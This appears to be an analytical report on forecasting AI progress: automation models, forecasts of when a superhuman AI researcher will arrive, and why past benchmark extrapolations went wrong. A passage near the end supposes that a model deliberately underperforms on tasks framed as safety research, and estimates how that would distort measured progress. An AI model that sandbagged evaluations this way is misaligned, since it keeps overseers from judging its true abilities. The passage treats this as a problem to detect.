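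The second equation gives the speed at which methods improve. *L* is the human workforce. The equation divides *L* by 1 − *f* because people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI takes over half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ set the contributions of labour and compute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Better methods raise *f*, which frees people to improve methods faster.

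Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. Methods were improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If 1/*v* is 3, going from half the tasks to 99% of them requires effective compute to grow about a millionfold. At a constant 13-fold a year, this would take 5.4 years. Kwa's range for 1/*v*, from 1.5 to 4.2, gives 2.7 to 7.5 years. Forecasters who use effective compute instead of the horizon therefore still have to decide how much capability is enough.

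The full model lets growth change over time, and its median date for 99% automation is in 2032 (METR's note gives both the middle and the end of that year). To keep the model conservative, Kwa assumed that AI never automates all the work, that tasks can't substitute for each other, and that research taste provides no separate boost. Most simulations still produced at least 300 times as much research output by 2035.

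Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That conclusion is too strong, because Kwa built the model behind it in about 15 hours and its inputs are mostly educated guesses. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, since AI automated so little research before 2025.

The model's starting point may also be out of date, and a higher one would make the forecast date earlier. METR's *Notes* summarise Kwa's argument from July that the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. In this model, an uplift of 2 means that AI can do half the tasks, which is the top of the range Kwa assumed for January.

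### Forecasts after METR's assessment

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
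| Extending Anthropic's chart of automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from running the model with many combinations of inputs and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In August, the model gave such a speedup a very low probability, so the model itself may be wrong. Filtering the runs changes only its inputs, not its structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

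The close agreement between the other dates is also less reassuring than it looks, because nearly all of them rest on evidence from Anthropic. If METR overestimated how much AI contributed to the company's acceleration, or if staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, several of the dates would shift in the same direction.

Anthropic's automation chart is the most concrete of these sources, but the date it gives depends on the shape of the curve fitted to it. A straight line through Anthropic's estimates of the share of research Claude leads, about 1% in February and 26% in August, reaches 100% in February 2028. An S-curve through the same two points reaches 99% around June 2027. Two points aren't enough to determine which shape is right. Both forecasts also cover only work that Claude leads under human supervision. Before a company could dismiss its researchers, it would need AI to work at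 the next level of automation, where the chart still shows 0% and there is no trend to extend.

Cotra describes a faster possibility. If the acceleration keeps compounding, an extrapolation that Cotra calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, if the pace doubles, a year's worth of progress at the old rate takes six months. If the next year's worth takes three months, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, all the following years' worth of progress would fit into 12 months. This is the same arithmetic as the infinite horizon in *AI 2027*, with much more aggressive numbers. Cotra treats the tenfold speedup of researchers behind the extrapolation as very uncertain.

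In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The post also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to METR's assessment and should have made much of the change in their forecasts months earlier.

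Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed position. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration but did not rule out experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no increase in uplift. Less of the acceleration would then come from AI, and the feedback that brings the dates forward would be weaker.

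Tadepalli also finds the reported uplift implausible. If AI really made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its frontier models. In OpenAI's staff survey, the corresponding figures were 40% and 30%, which Tadepalli converts into a speedup of only 1.3 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair because, as Tadepalli notes, the alternative in the survey was an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI. It still makes a twelvefold uplift hard to accept without better evidence than informal staff polls.

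Google DeepMind's progress is another reason for doubt. Its public models caught up with its rivals' during 2026, although its figures on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If better internal models were already the main driver of progress, the companies that had them should have pulled further ahead. Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

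The forecasts differ most on what happens after AI research is automated. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, so they expect this to follow automation quickly. Tadepalli answers that automated researchers may still lack data from fields outside AI research, and that METR's assessment contains no evidence about how long collecting it would take. Someone could therefore accept every date in the November table and still expect superintelligence to take many more years.

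## When have extrapolated curves misled, and why?

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2027 yet, but the target dates of many older forecasts have passed. Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated progress, and some underestimated it on one measure while overestimating it on another.

### Test scores for the end of 2025

In early 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) predicted how well AI agents would do on three tests in January 2026. The study, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the training programme MATS, compared six methods. Two used an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score directly from its release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a general rating of the model, then used that rating to predict the score. The rating was either a single number extracted from many benchmarks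 or the model's standing on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

Pimpale and colleagues compared the methods by backtesting them, fitting each to older models and checking its predictions for newer ones. Predicting a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, and then its score from that rating, gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. Using a rating based on benchmarks instead reduced the error to 8.2, but they chose Chatbot Arena because nearly every leading model had a rating there.

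For two of the tests, they made a low forecast from results with their own simple scaffold and a high forecast that also used the best published results. Around the same time, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Test | Pimpale and colleagues (low / high) | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
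|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 54% / 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 55% / 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | None | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's median forecast was almost exactly right on two tests. On Cybench, it predicted a 27-point rise, but scores rose by 47 points. Epoch AI thinks some forecasters ignored the existing trend and others assumed companies wouldn't want to publish high scores on a hacking test.

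Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, about a year later than models actually did. The actual date was inside their 95% interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so it ruled out very little. The outcome is also less certain than it looks in the table, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but neither was tested.

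The survey's revenue forecasts were much less accurate. Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the companies were already at about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

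Participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later, so accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show whose longer-term forecast is right.

### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon, about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly under 20 hours for the end of the year. Cotra added a few hours in case the recent pace was faster, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the forecast already felt "much too conservative", and guessed that the horizon would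 pass 100 hours by December.

By November, the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take people about 40 hours. That is well above Cotra's January median but less than half the revised guess. The comparison is rough because METR used new tasks for that measurement, but Cotra's correction looks too large. Cotra based it partly on agents having built a web browser and a C compiler, which have unusually precise specifications.

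In autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt examined a much bolder forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*. Anthropic had told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6%. Working backwards, he estimated that the forecast would require research engineers to be working about five times as fast by September 2026, and AI to be able to do virtually all research engineering by that December.

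The December milestone has not arrived. The forecast itself has a later deadline, since Greenblatt proposed counting it as false if AI clearly falls short at the start of July 2027.

Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower than the schedule. He forecast that by December 2026 agents would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a company's engineer about a day. METR's trend implied a time horizon of 16 hours by then. Models reached 16 hours by May at the latest, so Greenblatt underestimated progress on METR's tests. He may have slightly overestimated progress on work inside an AI company. In October, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided, but that figure covers only the tasks its researchers chose to delegate, so it isn't conclusive.

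It is also unclear whether Greenblatt's forecast of a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speedup in 2026 was wrong. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speedup for Anthropic, but that includes every cause of faster progress. If Greenblatt meant only the part due to AI, and other causes contributed a factor of 1.5, AI contributed a factor of about 1.27 (1.9 / 1.5), and the forecast was right.

Some of the clearest misses were predictions that AI would not do something soon. According to 80,000 Hours, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy compared them to a powerful alien tool. Others had argued that agents first needed some missing ability, such as being able to keep learning on the job, but agents became useful to programmers without any obvious progress on that.

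Company leaders have instead overestimated the pace of progress. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this had not happened by autumn. Even at Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code was only somewhat above 80% in May 2026.

### Grading whole scenarios

A scenario makes many predictions, so a single figure for its overall accuracy can hide large errors in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. Some measures lagged, including SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

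The grade for time horizons depends on which curve is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published, because their graph contained an error. The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and counting all 15 equally would have raised the average pace to 75%.

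In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. They said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, and they had also expected China to merge its AI projects by then. In November, they calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that the speedup caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, *AI 2027* overestimated how quickly AI would improve on a standard coding test but underestimated how quickly it would produce the acceleration that such tests were supposed to help predict.

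Outsiders have also graded the scenario. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counts 27 of its 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as still emerging or not yet testable. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an earlier essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and four as open or too early to grade. It rates the remaining prediction, that openly released models would fade, as clearly wrong.

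The State of AI Report has the longest record. This annual review makes about ten predictions for the following year and later grades them. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to judge without probabilities, because someone who predicts surprising events should miss often.

### When training methods change

Pimpale and colleagues fitted nearly all their curves to models that had improved mainly through pretraining. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only months earlier, and the researchers warned that their forecasts might prove too low because of such models. Backtesting couldn't detect this problem, because it tested how well curves fitted to older models predicted the performance of slightly newer models of the same kind. Some backtests covered only two months, while the actual forecast covered almost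 a year.

A change in a trend's slope can quickly invalidate a longer-term forecast. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. The pace of progress at Anthropic then roughly doubled, and forecasters still disagree about whether this came from a delayed gain from reinforcement learning or from AI's help with the research.

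Agents can also suddenly become much more useful while their abilities improve steadily, because delegating a job saves time only once they are reliable enough. 80,000 Hours calls this the best available explanation for the sudden enthusiasm for agents in late 2025. A forecaster tracking only how many programmers relied on agents would have had little warning.

### Faulty, leaked and missing tasks

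OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. In the previous six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or flaws in the tasks explained the slow progress.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen from those its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited. Some tests accepted only one way of writing a fix. For example, one task's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

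Those 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task but none of these would score 83.6%, below both the survey's forecast of 88% and the high forecast of 87%. The forecasters may therefore have predicted the models' abilities roughly correctly but not accounted for the faulty tasks. Epoch AI had doubted this explanation because earlier analyses put the share of faulty tasks at 5% to 10%, and models had collectively solved 87% of the tasks.

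Leaked answers help explain how models could solve faulty tasks. The tasks come from public software projects, which companies use as training data. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, equivalent to 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes.

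Faulty tasks flatten a curve near the top, and tasks with leaked answers raise it. The two errors don't cancel exactly, because models learn more leaked answers over time while the number of faulty tasks stays the same. OpenAI now recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks.

Even a flawless test stops measuring progress well once models can solve most of its tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which left only five for measuring how much better the next model was.

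Adding longer tasks may not fully fix the time horizon as a measure, because length could mean something different for very long tasks. Cotra points out that several people can usefully divide a project that takes months, but not an hour of debugging. A year-long project may be mostly a collection of jobs that take a few weeks each, just as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred very short tasks. If so, agents that can do 80-hour tasks might soon manage much bigger projects, and the time horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way will fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

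### What companies train for and testers can see

A benchmark score partly measures how hard companies have tried to raise it. Some staff at AI companies are employed to improve results on SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic often lists it first when it announces a model. Coding gets more attention than any other skill because customers pay for it, programs can check the results, and it helps companies build better AI. Extending the coding curve to other work therefore gives dates that are too early unless companies put similar effort into that work. The opposite mistake is to assume that a neglected skill will keep improving slowly after companies start training for it.

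Testers also differ in how much effort they put into getting high scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used, and 62.2% with the best public one. This gap moved their forecast date for a score of 90% by almost two years, from March 2026 with the best scaffold to January 2028 with the simple one. Their forecast errors also fit this explanation. The high forecast was slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified, where many people had already worked on raising scores, while the forecasts were much too low for Cybench and RE-Bench, where few had.

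Outsiders also can't test models that companies keep to themselves. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 index points a year, a released model three months behind the best internal one would score about 7 points lower. A constant delay would shift the public curve later without changing its slope, but a growing delay would make the curve too flat. Mowshowitz notes that, in Anthropic's case, someone looking only at public models could mistake a faster trend for a single jump.

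A model could also perform below its ability without disclosing it. Suppose it completes 16% of a set of coding tasks when the instructions describe them as AI capabilities research, but only 10% when the instructions describe the same tasks as safety research.

This would be a measurement error as well as a safety problem. In METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a drop in success from 16% to 10% corresponds to a time horizon about 2.5 times shorter. If time horizons double every 105 days, that drop would make a model look four and a half months less advanced than it was. Other tests have different curves, so this is only a rough estimate of the error's size.

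A curve based on tasks framed as safety research would show too little progress if newer models deliberately underperformed on them more than older models did. If every model underperformed by the same amount, the slope would be unchanged. Better scaffolds and more attempts, the usual remedies for weak elicitation, might not help if the underperformance is deliberate. Giving the model the same task under several descriptions would at least reveal some of it.

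### Exponential and S-shaped curves

An S-shaped curve is hard to tell apart from an exponential one early on. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and at first double in each period. One keeps doubling, while the other follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100:

value = 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−*t*))

where *t* is the number of periods.

| Periods | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
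| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 |

After three periods, the curves differ by about 6%. METR's intervals for most earlier models ran from half to twice the estimate. With errors that large, a single measurement couldn't distinguish the curves until the seventh period, when the S-curve would already have passed half its ceiling. Early data also give little indication of how high the ceiling is. If it were 1,000, the S-curve's value after three periods would be 7.9.

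Forecasters sometimes know that growth must slow without knowing when. In May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion and growing at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. 80,000 Hours calculates that, at this rate, Anthropic's revenue would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028. The growth has to slow before then, but the revenue curve alone doesn't show whether it will slow at $100 billion or $1 trillion.

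A percentage score must flatten as it nears 100%, even if the models are improving as fast as ever. Pimpale and colleagues therefore fitted S-curves to benchmark scores, a method that works only with the right ceiling. They assumed ceilings of 100% for SWE-bench Verified and 1.67 for RE-Bench. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified made its practical maximum lower than 100%, and Epoch AI estimated that the highest possible average on RE-Bench was 1.82. Some people in the AI Digest survey predicted RE-Bench scores above that estimate.

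### Abilities without a curve

Extrapolation requires past measurements, and some abilities have none. OpenAI rates the danger that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that this rating would rise from medium to high, and it did. The rating could rise if a model either invented truly new threats or gave enough help to someone with only basic training. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent such threats, but forecasters had no familiar score that tracked how much a model could help a person with basic training.

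Until recently, the AI Futures Project had to guess how quickly AI's research taste was improving. Lifland raised the estimated rate after preliminary results from a new test by P-Zero Research, and Halstead noted that Claude Opus 5 seemed to match human experts on the test's tasks. The test covers only problems with checkable answers. Nobody has comparable data over time on how well AI chooses which problems a company should work on, so any forecast of when AI will be able to make that choice depends on an assumption about how it relates to abilities that people do measure.

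This assumption can be wrong in either direction. The unmeasured ability might need an advance that no benchmark reflects, or it might emerge along with the measured ones, as useful coding agents did before anyone had solved continual learning.

### Which trend claims have held up?

Forecasters have done best when predicting that a broad measure would keep rising over about a year. Predictions that AI was about to hit a wall have failed repeatedly since 2022. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose steadily until 2024 and faster after that. Even on the most pessimistic reading 80,000 Hours considers, progress in late 2025 was as fast as it had ever been. A broad index is easier to forecast partly because it depends less on one faulty test or one company's priorities.

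Forecasts of the effects of higher scores have a worse record. Revenue was almost twice the survey's forecast, public concern was about a third of the forecast level, and progress on coding tests did not produce the kind of workplace that Anthropic's forecast seemed to require by September 2026. To predict these effects, a forecaster has to get the curve right and also know how managers, customers or voters will respond to the progress.

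For time horizons, the recent growth rate has been a better guide than the long-run one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. A year later, the best model would have reached about 16 hours at the long-run rate of doubling every seven months, or 40 hours at the recent rate of doubling every four, which is close to the reported horizon of a working week. This is one comparison across two sets of tasks, and the faster rate is easy to pick in hindsight. In May, extrapolating the recent growth rate of Anthropic's revenue would have predicted 85-fold growth in a year.
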